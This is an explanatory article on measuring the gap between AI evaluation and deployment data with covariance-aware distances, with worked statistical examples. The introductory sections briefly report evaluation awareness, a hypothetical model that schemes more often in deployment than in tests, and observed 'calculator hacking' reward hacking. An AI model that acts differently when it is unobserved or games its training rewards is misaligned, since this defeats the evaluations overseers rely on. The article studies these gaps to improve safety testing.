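# Measuring the difference between AI evaluation and deployment data with full-covariance distances

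## Why compare evaluation and deployment data, and what is compared

Developers test an AI system on one set of inputs, then release it to people who supply another. The inputs or transcripts from testing are the system's evaluation data, and those from real use are its deployment data. A full-covariance distance measures how far apart two such data sets are, taking into account the average and spread of their features and which features vary together.

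Test results carry over to real use only as far as the test inputs resemble real ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a language model, must be able to trust their pre-deployment evaluations to generalise to the deployed model. This trust may fail, according to the report, if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

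*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a short proof that what an evaluation shows about deployment depends on how closely the two sets of inputs resemble each other. Suppose a tester draws prompts from one distribution (an assignment of probabilities to possible inputs) and sees no harmful response. This limits how high the harm rate can plausibly be on that distribution. It sets no upper limit for deployment, because the model might respond harmfully only to inputs that the tester almost never draws and that users send almost all the time. To rule this out, the tester needs some assumption that links the two distributions.

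The case in the proof is extreme, but Kaur also measured a gap in real data. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, had a similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on how Kaur turned the text into numbers. Their similarity to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was about 0.06. Kaur warns against reading too much into this gap because the LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, and a collection of attacks could be far from ordinary use but close to what real attackers send. Deployment data contain different kinds of use, so any distance to them depends on which kinds were sampled.

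A medical experiment suggests how much the difference between evaluation and deployment inputs can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten scenarios written by doctors and had 1,298 members of the public work through the same scenarios, most of them with a model's help. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full text, but in 65.7% of conversations when participants described the scenario themselves. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Under 34.5% of the participants' own final answers included a relevant condition, partly because people did not take up correct suggestions, a failure that comparing inputs would not reveal.

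### Equal averages, unequal risk

The obvious way to compare two data sets is to compare their averages. A constructed example shows why this is not enough.

Suppose that every input has a risk score and that harm occurs whenever the score exceeds 3. The scores follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a mean of 0 in both testing and use, but their standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, is 1 in testing and 1.5 in use. In testing, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and 0.135% of inputs exceed it. In use, the threshold is only 3/1.5 = 2 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.3% of inputs exceed it. The harm rate is about 17 times higher in use, even though the means are the same. Without a change in spread, the mean would have to rise by a full standard deviation to produce the same increase.

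The factor grows as the harm becomes rarer. The same change in spread multiplies the rate by 4 when the threshold is 2 and by about 120 when it is 4.

More careful statistics on the test side would not help. A test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, would find no harm about half the time, since 0.99865 to the power 520 is roughly 0.5. By Kaur's calculation, such a result supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, at 95% confidence. That bound is correct for the evaluation data, but the deployment rate in the example is four times the bound.

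*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) samples many responses to a single query and takes the share that shows some unwanted behaviour as the query's "elicitation probability". One of its measures of deployment risk is the one used in the example above, the fraction of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold. The paper notes that a test can miss failures because deployment queries may come from a different distribution, or because there may be far more of them. Its method assumes a single distribution and forecasts the effect of the number of queries, whereas the example changes the distribution and leaves out the number of queries.

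Their results also show how much the example depends on the assumption that scores are Gaussian. When they fitted a normal distribution to transformed elicitation probabilities and used it to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment, the forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that used only the ten highest scores. The 17-fold figure is therefore only a guide when scores are not Gaussian, though it is exact when they are.

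### From a data set to a cloud of vectors

Evaluators rarely have a ready-made risk score for every input. They have text, which has no standard deviation. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) study how user prompts change over time. They point out that nobody knows the true distribution over texts, so any measurement must use a proxy.

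The crudest proxy records surface features of the input, such as its length or the words in it. A text embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a separate model computes from the whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An activation is a vector that the model under test computes while producing its response, so it reflects how that model represents the input. With either kind of vector, each input is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and a data set is a cloud of these points.

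A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one activation vector per token. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 vectors at each layer. To get one vector per prompt, the analyst chooses a layer and either keeps the vector at one position, often the last, or averages the vectors. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, average over all tokens at the final layer. This gives one vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence for GPT-OSS-20B, and one of 1,024 numbers for BERT-large, an older and smaller model.

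These choices affect the spread of the cloud. If token vectors varied independently around a common mean, an average over 400 tokens would have a quarter of the variance of an average over 100. Real tokens are not independent, but averaging over more of them should still reduce the variance. If users write longer prompts than testers do, pooled activations may therefore differ in spread because of length alone. The comparison also needs the same model, layer and pooling rule for both datasets.

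A difference that a person would notice may not move the cloud of activations. Ponde and colleagues found that, in two image classifiers, photographs of Turkish roads departed from the typical activation pattern for Indian roads, while sleeping and standing cats gave nearly identical results. A small distance means that the data sets are similar in the chosen representation, but they may still differ in ways it does not encode.

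### Mean, variance and covariance

The mean of a cloud is its centre, which one finds by averaging each coordinate separately. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two coordinates a and b measures how they vary together:

cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

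The covariance of a and b is positive when they tend to lie above their means on the same inputs, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix, usually written Σ, is a table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points has coordinates with variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2. Its covariance matrix Σ then has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying Σ by the vector (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is 6 times the original vector. A direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The other eigenvector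 of Σ is (1, −2), with eigenvalue 1. The cloud is a slanted ellipse with variance 6 along its long axis and 1 along its short one, and the slant can't be determined from the diagonal variances, 5 and 2, alone.

A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions extends the bell curve to such clouds. Its mean and covariance matrix Σ determine it completely. Any weighted sum of its coordinates also follows a bell curve, with variance wᵀΣw, where w is the list of weights. This variance depends on the off-diagonal entries of Σ, so they can change how often a score computed as a weighted sum crosses a threshold.

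One can compare two data sets by their means only, by their means and variances, or by their means and full covariance matrices. A version of the threshold example with three coordinates shows a difference that only the full covariance matrices capture. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in both data sets, but the coordinates are uncorrelated in the evaluation data, while every pair has correlation 0.625 in the deployment data. The risk score is the sum of the coordinates divided by √3. Its variance in the evaluation data is 3/3 = 1. In the deployment data, the six off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix add 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 to the variance of the sum, so the score has variance 6.75/3 = 2.25 and standard deviation 1.5. If both data sets are Gaussian, the harm rate again rises about 17-fold.

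| Summary | Values per data set for an activation of 2,880 numbers | Difference in the three-coordinate example |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 2,880 | None |
| Means and variances | 5,760 | None |
| Means and full covariance | 4,151,520 | All three correlations |

The same change in correlations can also lower a risk. A score built from the difference between two of the coordinates would have a variance of 2 in testing and 0.75 in use. A covariance matrix describes the spread in every direction, but it doesn't identify which directions matter for harm.

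Ponde and colleagues point out that two classes can have the same centre but differently shaped clouds, and they looked for this in 100 tweets with hate speech and 100 without. The centres were practically indistinguishable. In both language models, distances between the classes were 1.012 times those within them, compared with a ratio of more than 1.4 for computer science and Shakespeare. They then compared the range of values of each neuron (each coordinate) separately, which ignores correlations. By this measure, the two kinds of tweet were closer than any other pair among six categories of text.

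To compare the covariance matrices, Ponde and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, then shuffled the class labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. The observed difference was larger than chance would usually give in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) but not in BERT-large (p = 0.13). They conclude that the distinction disappears in both the means and the covariances. Given the GPT-OSS-20B result, the classes could still differ in covariance without differing in mean, though one such result out of two is weak evidence.

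### A change in inputs and a change in behaviour

To calculate a model's overall harm rate, multiply how often each input occurs by the probability that the model responds harmfully to it, then add up the results. A distance between data sets compares how often the inputs occur in each. If these frequencies change but the response to any given input does not, the change is called covariate shift. Seegmiller and Preum classify changes in user prompts as covariate shift. The threshold examples are also covariate shift, since a score above 3 leads to harm in both settings.

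The model's response to the same task can also change between evaluation and deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like contexts, with the tasks held fixed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs and the differential is −20 percentage points, so the rate in deployment is 25%. Comparing only the tasks would show no difference.

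Where the line falls depends on what counts as the input. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate the task from its context (the system prompt, available tools and formatting). But the model processes the context too, so activations may differ between test and deployment even when the tasks are identical. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues summarised real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute into tasks and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. Because the tasks match, differences from the original sessions point to the environment.

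In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much a shift in inputs contributes to forecasting errors. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model, GPT-5.4, write the next response. They compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its responses to conversations from its own period to isolate the shift in inputs. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses with its responses in production, where tools, for instance, may behave differently, to isolate the effect of the environment.

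The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2, a 21-fold error. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. But these test inputs were recent user conversations. Hand-written test prompts may be much further from deployment data, and the researchers did not break down the error for those.

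## Two distributions with equal means and opposite correlations

The smallest case in which only the correlation differs needs two coordinates. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation rises with how technical a request is, and the other with how formally its author writes. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 in both data sets. Testers write technical requests formally and everyday requests casually, so the correlation is +0.9 in the evaluation data. Users do the opposite, so it is −0.9 in the deployment data. The covariance matrices are

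A (evaluation) = rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1)

B (deployment) = rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1)

The distance between the means is 0 for this pair. A diagonal distance, which compares the mean and variance of each coordinate and ignores correlations, is also 0. The Fréchet distance, which uses the whole covariance matrix, is about 2.26.

Both clouds are thin ellipses at right angles to each other, with variance 1.9 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one. This difference can greatly affect risk. Suppose the model fails on technical requests in casual language. We can score the risk as the technical coordinate minus the formal one, divided by √2, with harm occurring above 3. In testing, the score has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32, so the threshold is 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the data are Gaussian, about one input in 10²¹ exceeds it. In use, the standard deviation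 is √1.9, or 1.38, and 1.5% of inputs exceed the threshold under the same assumption.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) tested a milder version of this case. Each of two features had the same Gaussian distribution in the old and new data, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. Mougan Navarro drew 50,000 samples from each data set and compared one feature at a time with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two one-dimensional distributions. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60, so the test detected no difference. More data would not have helped, because each feature on its own has the same distribution in both data sets.

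The change did affect a model trained to predict the product of the two features. When Mougan Navarro tested each feature's estimated contribution to the model's predictions instead of the feature itself, the p-values fell below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. He cautions that testing many covariances directly is difficult and can produce false alarms. With only two features, a direct test would have been easy, since a change of 0.2 in a correlation is about 30 standard errors at this sample size.

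### The least movement between two clouds

The Fréchet distance comes from a question about moving points: how far must the points of one cloud travel to form the other? A pairing gives every point of the evaluation cloud a partner in the deployment cloud, and its cost is the average squared distance between partners. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing:

W₂² = minimum of E|X − Y|²

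X is a random evaluation point, Y is the deployment point paired with it, and E is the average. The minimum is over all pairings of X and Y that leave the distribution of each unchanged.

On a line, matching points by rank minimizes the average squared movement. For example, the data sets {0, 1, 5} and {1, 2, 3} both have mean 2. Matching lowest with lowest, middle with middle and highest with highest gives movements of 1, 1 and 2, so the squared distance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Matching them in reverse order would give an average squared movement of 8.67.

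Points in two dimensions can't be paired by rank, and natural pairings can move them farther than necessary. Flipping the sign of the formal coordinate turns the evaluation ellipse into the deployment ellipse. Each point moves by twice the size of that coordinate, and the average squared distance is 4. A quarter turn about the centre also produces the right ellipse, and the average squared distance is again 4. Pairing the points at random gives the same average. The smallest possible average is 2.26, and finding the pairing that achieves it takes some algebra.

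### Separating the means from the rest

The difference between the means can be dealt with first. Write m_X and m_Y for the two means. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, prove the split by writing X − Y as (X − m_X) − (Y − m_Y) + (m_X − m_Y) and expanding the square:

E|X − Y|² = |m_X − m_Y|² + E|(X − m_X) − (Y − m_Y)|²

The cross term vanishes because X − m_X and Y − m_Y both average to 0. The mean term, |m_X − m_Y|², is the same for every pairing, so the optimal pairing minimises the other term. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is therefore the squared difference of the means plus the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions after shifting both to mean 0. This holds for any two distributions with finite variances, including non-Gaussian ones.

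However, one cause can contribute to both terms. Suppose every value of a coordinate with mean 10 and variance 1 grows by 10%. The mean rises by 1 and the standard deviation by 0.1, so the mean term is 1 and the remaining term is 0.01. Hamm and Korzeniowski's result for rescaled clouds gives the same total, 1.01. An analyst who saw only the split might conclude that the cloud had moved and kept its shape, when the model had actually scaled up every value.

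### The covariance term

For two clouds centred at 0, the cost of a pairing is

E|X − Y|² = E|X|² + E|Y|² − 2 E(X·Y)

where X·Y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. E|X|² is the total variance of the evaluation cloud, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of A. Mathematicians call this sum the trace and write it tr A. Only the last part, E(X·Y), depends on the pairing. The cheapest pairing makes it as large as possible, so partners should lie on the same side of the centre and far points should go with far points.

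In one dimension, a correlation cannot exceed 1, so E(XY) cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, σ_A σ_B. The lowest possible cost is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_A σ_B, which equals (σ_A − σ_B)².

In several dimensions, the variances and covariances of X and Y taken together must still form a valid covariance matrix, one that gives no weighted sum a negative variance. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, show that the largest E(X·Y) under this condition is tr √(√A B √A). The square root of a covariance matrix is the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the square roots of the eigenvalues. Adding the mean term back gives the Fréchet distance:

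|m_X − m_Y|² + tr A + tr B − 2 tr √(√A B √A)

The part after the mean term is the covariance term, or squared Bures distance. *Averaging on the Bures-Wasserstein manifold* (2021) credits the underlying geometry to a 1969 paper by Bures. Quantum information theorists use the same quantity to measure the difference between states. Bhatia and colleagues prove that it is 0 only when A and B are identical, so any change in a variance or a correlation makes it positive.

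The formula gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussian clouds, and a lower bound on the squared distance between other clouds with the same means and covariance matrices.

### When the clouds share their axes

The formula becomes much simpler when A and B have the same eigenvectors. Each axis along a shared eigenvector can then be treated separately, and the covariance term is the sum, over these axes, of the squared difference between the two distributions' standard deviations.

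The opposite-correlation pair is of this kind. Its shared axes are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Along (1, 1) the variance is 1.9 in the evaluation data and 0.1 in the deployment data, and along (1, −1) these values change places. The covariance term is therefore

(√1.9 − √0.1)² + (√0.1 − √1.9)² = 1.128 + 1.128 = 2.256

The eigenvalues must be matched by axis, not by size. Sorting each matrix's eigenvalues before subtracting would pair 1.9 with 1.9 and 0.1 with 0.1, giving 0.

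If the correlations are +ρ and −ρ, the same calculation gives 4 − 4√(1 − ρ²). The distance is 0.08 at ρ = 0.2, 0.54 at ρ = 0.5 and 3.44 at ρ = 0.99, and it approaches 4 as the ellipses narrow to crossed lines. It grows slowly when ρ is small, so weak correlations add little to it even when they have opposite signs in the two distributions.

The covariance matrix of uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 is the identity. Every direction is an eigenvector of the identity, so the shortcut applies for any other covariance matrix. In Mougan Navarro's example, the variances along the two axes go from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.8, and the distance is only 0.02. In the earlier three-coordinate example, where all three correlations rose from 0 to 0.625, the variances become 2.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The distance is 0.55, and more than half of it comes from the two directions in which the spread shrank.

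These distances are in the squared units of the activations. Doubling every activation would multiply them by four, so a Fréchet distance can only be interpreted relative to a reference scale. In the opposite-correlation pair, each cloud has a total variance of 2, and the distance between the clouds is 2.26. Two clouds of identical shape would have the same distance if their centres were about 1.5 units apart.

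Equal distances do not imply equal risks. Shifts that do the same harm can also have different distances. In the earlier threshold example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 produced the same harm rate as raising the mean by 1, but the Fréchet distance is (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25 for the change in spread and 1 for the change in mean.

### The same ellipse at another angle

Most pairs of covariance matrices do not share their eigenvectors. Take an evaluation cloud with variances 4 and 1 and no correlation, and suppose that the deployment cloud is the same ellipse turned by 45°. The matrices are

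A = rows (4, 0) and (0, 1)

B = rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5)

Both have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and both have total variance 5. Any comparison of total variance, or of sorted eigenvalues, gives 0.

For matrices with two rows and two columns, one can find the covariance term without computing a matrix square root. Suppose that M has eigenvalues p and q, neither of them negative. The trace of √M is √p + √q, and its square is p + q + 2√(pq). Since p + q is the trace of M and pq is its determinant,

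tr √M = √(tr M + 2√(det M))

The matrix √A B √A has the same eigenvalues as the plain product AB, as Hamm and Korzeniowski note, so M can be AB. Here AB has rows (10, 6) and (1.5, 2.5), with trace 12.5 and determinant 16. The trace of its square root is √(12.5 + 8) = √20.5 = 4.528, and the covariance term is

5 + 5 − 2 × 4.528 = 0.945

The shared-axes shortcut slightly overestimates the covariance term in this example. Subtracting √B from √A and adding up the squares of the entries gives exactly 1. Bhatia and colleagues show that this sum equals the covariance term when the matrices share their eigenvectors. In general, √B must first be multiplied by the rotation or reflection that brings it closest to √A, which never increases the sum. Here, that step reduces it to 0.945.

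The shortcut for two-by-two matrices also gives a formula for any angle. If an ellipse with variances a and b along its axes turns by an angle θ, the covariance term is

2(a + b) − 2√((a + b)² − (a − b)² sin²θ)

For a round cloud, a equals b and the distance is 0, since turning a circle changes nothing. The opposite-correlation pair is the case a = 1.9, b = 0.1 and θ = 90°, and the formula again gives 2.256. For the ellipse with variances 4 and 1, the distances are:

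| Angle between the ellipses | Diagonal distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 30° | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 45° | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 60° | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At 15° the diagonal distance is about a tenth of the Fréchet distance, because a small rotation introduces correlation but changes the variances little. At 90° neither cloud has any correlation, so the two distances agree.

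The diagonal distance never exceeds the Fréchet distance. Any pairing of the clouds also pairs the values of each coordinate, and the movement along that coordinate is at least as large as under the best one-dimensional pairing. A large diagonal distance is therefore good evidence of a large Fréchet distance, but a small one is weak evidence that the distributions are similar, because it depends on the axes used to represent the activations. In the opposite-correlation example, rotating the axes by 45° would raise the diagonal distance from 0 to 2.256.

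### How the cheapest pairing moves each point

For Gaussian clouds, the cheapest pairing follows a simple rule. It subtracts the evaluation mean from a point x, multiplies the result by a matrix T, and adds the deployment mean:

y = m_Y + T(x − m_X)

This rule is the optimal transport map. In one dimension, T is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ_B/σ_A. In several dimensions,

T = (√A)⁻¹ √(√A B √A) (√A)⁻¹

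T satisfies TAT = B, so applying it to any data with covariance A produces points with the deployment covariance. This does not guarantee that the points follow the whole deployment distribution, but they do if the original data and the deployment data are both Gaussian. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) extends this result to other pairs of distributions with elliptical contours, provided that both have the same radial profile.

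Many matrices transform a cloud with covariance A into one with covariance B. For the opposite-correlation pair, these include the quarter turn and the sign flip. T is the only one that is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without turning or reflecting it. Hamm and Korzeniowski explain why a rotation cannot be the optimal transport map. By a theorem of Brenier, the optimal map must be the gradient of a convex function (roughly, the slope of a bowl-shaped surface). A matrix meets this condition only if it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. This rules out the quarter turn, which is not symmetric, and the sign flip, which has an eigenvalue of −1.

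For the opposite-correlation pair, T stretches the cloud by a factor of √19 (about 4.36) along (1, −1) and shrinks it by the same factor along (1, 1). A request at (1, 1), which is both technical and formal, gets a partner at (0.23, 0.23). A request at (0.2, −0.2), slightly more technical and slightly less formal than average, gets a partner at (0.87, −0.87). These partners are a device for measuring the distance and do not show that a particular tester's prompt corresponds to a particular user's prompt.

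When the target is the original ellipse turned by 45°, rotating every point by 45° moves the points a mean squared distance of 2.93. T produces exactly the same ellipse with a mean squared distance of 0.94. It stretches the cloud by a factor of 1.57 along a line at 67.5° to the original long axis and shrinks it to 0.64 of its width at right angles to that line. For example, T moves the point (2, 0) to (1.55, 0.66), whereas the rotation moves it to (1.41, 1.41).

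Along the eigenvectors of T, the diagonal distance equals the Fréchet distance, even though the coordinates may remain correlated. T moves each coordinate along these axes independently of the others, so the optimal pairing reduces to a set of one-dimensional pairings. For the 45° pair, the variances along these axes are 1.44 and 3.56 in the evaluation data and 3.56 and 1.44 in the deployment data, and each axis contributes 0.47 to the total. The Fréchet distance is thus the largest diagonal distance that any choice of perpendicular axes can produce. But finding the right axes requires both full covariance matrices, so this does not save any work.

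The formula for T requires evaluation data that vary in every direction. If the evaluation data have no variance in a direction where the deployment data vary, multiplying them by a matrix cannot create that variance. The distance still exists, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* obtains it by adding a small variance to every direction and letting this addition shrink to 0. This matters for language models because a data set with fewer inputs than coordinates always has directions without variance.

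### From Fréchet's paper to image generators

Maurice Fréchet published the one-dimensional version in 1957. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces how he began with two random numbers that occur together, took the root-mean-square difference between them, and looked for its lowest value over all joint distributions that leave each number's own distribution unchanged. With means a and a′, standard deviations σ and σ′, and ρ now standing for the highest correlation that any pairing can reach, his squared distance is

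(a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2σσ′ρ

When the two distributions differ only in location and scale, ρ is 1 and the distance reduces to (a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)². Fréchet's examples included the normal, Laplace and uniform distributions.

Rearranged, his formula also has a third part, 2σσ′(1 − ρ), which means and variances leave out and which is positive whenever the shapes differ. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same division into location, size and shape for one-dimensional data. For the data sets {0, 1, 5} and {1, 2, 3}, the squared distance is 2, with location contributing 0, size 1.81 and shape 0.19, so a formula based on means and variances alone would give 1.81.

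Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, extended the result to any number of dimensions. They also recognised that the covariance term is itself the square of a distance between covariance matrices. They wrote its last part as 2 tr √(AB), which equals 2 tr √(√A B √A) because AB and √A B √A have the same eigenvalues.

Dowson and Landau's formula became widely known in machine learning through the Fréchet Inception Distance of 2017, a score for image generators. It compares real and generated images by passing both sets through an image-recognition network called Inception and applying the formula to the mean and covariance of each set's resulting vectors. Wu remarks that "Wasserstein" would have been an equally natural name. "Fréchet distance" can also mean a different quantity, a distance between two curves that goes back to Fréchet's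 1906 doctoral thesis.

Some published values are squared and others are not. Dowson and Landau wrote the formula for d², so their distance is its square root. The Fréchet Inception Distance is the squared value, and PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance*, which cites their paper, also returns the squared value. Only the square root obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. For example, if three data sets have equal means and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, the squared distance is 1 between the first and second, 1 between the second and third, and 4 between the first and third. Squared distances between successive months of deployment data therefore do not add up to the total change.

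## The same comparison by KL divergence and other covariance-aware measures

The Fréchet distance adds up squared movements, so it depends on the scale of the activations. Several other measures compare variances by their ratio, which has no units. For the pair with opposite correlations, KL divergence is about 8.53, the Bhattacharyya distance 0.83 and the affine-invariant distance 4.16. The Mahalanobis distance is 0 because it compares only the means, which are equal for this pair.

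The ratios are the eigenvalues, written λ, of the matrix A⁻¹B, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of the evaluation covariance matrix A. The inverse has the same eigenvectors as A, and each of its eigenvalues is 1 divided by the matching eigenvalue of A. Each λ is the factor by which the variance changes from evaluation to deployment along the corresponding eigenvector of A⁻¹B. For the opposite-correlation pair, these eigenvectors are the shared axes, and λ is 1.9/0.1 = 19 along (1, −1) and 1/19 along (1, 1).

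Multiplying every point of both clouds by the same invertible matrix leaves the values of λ unchanged. Any measure that depends on the covariances only through λ is therefore invariant to rescaling, while the Fréchet distance is invariant only to shifts, rotations and reflections. This can matter for activations because their scale may be arbitrary. In a simple network, doubling one coordinate and halving the weights applied to it leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling would change the Fréchet distance but not the KL divergence.

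### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence is the average log ratio of two probability densities, taken under one of them. For deployment relative to evaluation, it is the average of ln(deployment density / evaluation density) over the deployment data. *Multiple Sample Clustering* (2019) gives the formula for two Gaussians. With d coordinates and a difference Δ between the means, it is

KL = ½ [tr(A⁻¹B) − d + ln(det A / det B) + ΔᵀA⁻¹Δ]

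When the means are equal, this becomes half the sum of λ − 1 − ln λ over all the eigenvalues. For the opposite-correlation pair, the two directions contribute

½(19 − 1 − ln 19) + ½(1/19 − 1 + ln 19) = 7.53 + 1.00 = 8.53

The log ratio averages 8.53 over users' requests, which corresponds to a density about 5,000 times higher under the deployment Gaussian than under the evaluation one. The two axes contribute equally to the Fréchet distance, but 88% of the KL divergence comes from the axis along which users vary more than testers. In the earlier example, that was also the axis of the risk score.

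For correlations of +ρ and −ρ, the KL divergence is 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.083, close to the Fréchet distance of 0.081. At ρ = 0.99 it is 98.5, while the Fréchet distance is 3.44.

Swapping the two data sets usually changes the KL divergence. The opposite-correlation pair is an exception, because swapping only exchanges the variance ratios 19 and 1/19. In the threshold example, where the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, the divergence is 0.22 when averaged over deployment data and 0.13 when averaged over evaluation data. Averaged over deployment data, the divergence is 47.2 if test inputs have a tenth of the standard deviation of real ones, but only 1.8 if they have ten times the standard deviation. This average therefore suits an evaluator who is worried about untested inputs.

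KL divergence in this direction also limits how much the harm rate can rise, provided that the model responds to each input in the same way in both settings. Let p be the harm rate in testing and q the rate in use. Reducing every input to "harmful" or "harmless" cannot increase the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

In the threshold example, p is 0.135% and the KL divergence is 0.22, so q can be at most about 7.2%; its actual value is 2.3%. This bound could serve as the assumption linking the two distributions that Kaur's proof requires. It holds for any definition of harm, but calculating it requires the true divergence, and an estimate based on a Gaussian fit may be too low.

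### Overlap and logarithms of ratios

The Bhattacharyya distance measures how much two densities overlap. Wu defines it as −ln of the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is the integral of the square root of the product of the densities. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. For Gaussians, the distance uses the average covariance matrix C = (A + B)/2:

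D_B = ⅛ ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ + ½ ln(det C / √(det A × det B))

For the opposite-correlation pair, the off-diagonal entries cancel, so C is the identity matrix, with determinant 1. Both A and B have determinant 0.19, so the distance is ½ ln(1/0.19) = 0.83 and the coefficient is 0.44.

These values also show how well someone could tell the two data sets apart. *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) notes that the Bhattacharyya distance gives lower and upper bounds on the error rate of the best possible classifier. For equal numbers of evaluation and deployment requests, these bounds are 5% and 22%. The best classifier for this pair labels a request "evaluation" when its coordinates are both above or both below their means and "deployment" otherwise, and it is wrong 14.4% of the time.

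The affine-invariant distance uses only the logarithms of the variance ratios:

√((ln λ₁)² + (ln λ₂)² + …)

For the opposite-correlation pair, this distance is √2 × ln 19 = 4.16. Doubling a variance gives the same distance as halving it. *Geometric methods for estimation of structured covariances* (2011) derives the distance as the length of the shortest path between two covariance matrices, with small steps measured by KL divergence. For a small change, the KL divergence is about a quarter of the squared distance. In Mougan Navarro's example, where a correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.0204 and a quarter of the squared distance is 0.0208. Some authors put a factor of ½ under the square root, which would turn 4.16 into 2.94.

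The affine-invariant distance is the length of a shortest path, so it obeys the triangle inequality, unlike the KL divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance. But it ignores the means. The Fisher–Rao distance extends the idea to Gaussians that differ in both mean and covariance, but *Igeood* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that no closed formula is known for the general case. There is a formula for diagonal covariance matrices, but these leave out correlations, so it would miss the difference in the opposite-correlation pair.

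### How covariance changes the mean term

The Mahalanobis distance measures the difference between two means relative to a covariance matrix Σ, usually one that the two data sets share:

√(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the means. When two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the KL divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the Bhattacharyya distance is an eighth of that squared distance. *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) shows that the Fisher–Rao distance also increases with the Mahalanobis distance in this case. So all four measures rank mean shifts in the same order when the covariance is fixed.

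If the covariances differ, the mean term of the KL divergence depends on which data set's covariance matrix is inverted. Suppose the deployment mean in the opposite-correlation pair also moves, either by (1, 1) or by (1, −1). Both shifts have squared length 2, so each adds 2 to the Fréchet distance. The KL divergence of deployment from evaluation increases by 0.53 for (1, 1) and by 10 for (1, −1). The second increase is larger because testers' requests hardly vary along (1, −1). In the reverse KL divergence, the two increases are swapped. The Bhattacharyya distance increases by 0.25 for either shift.

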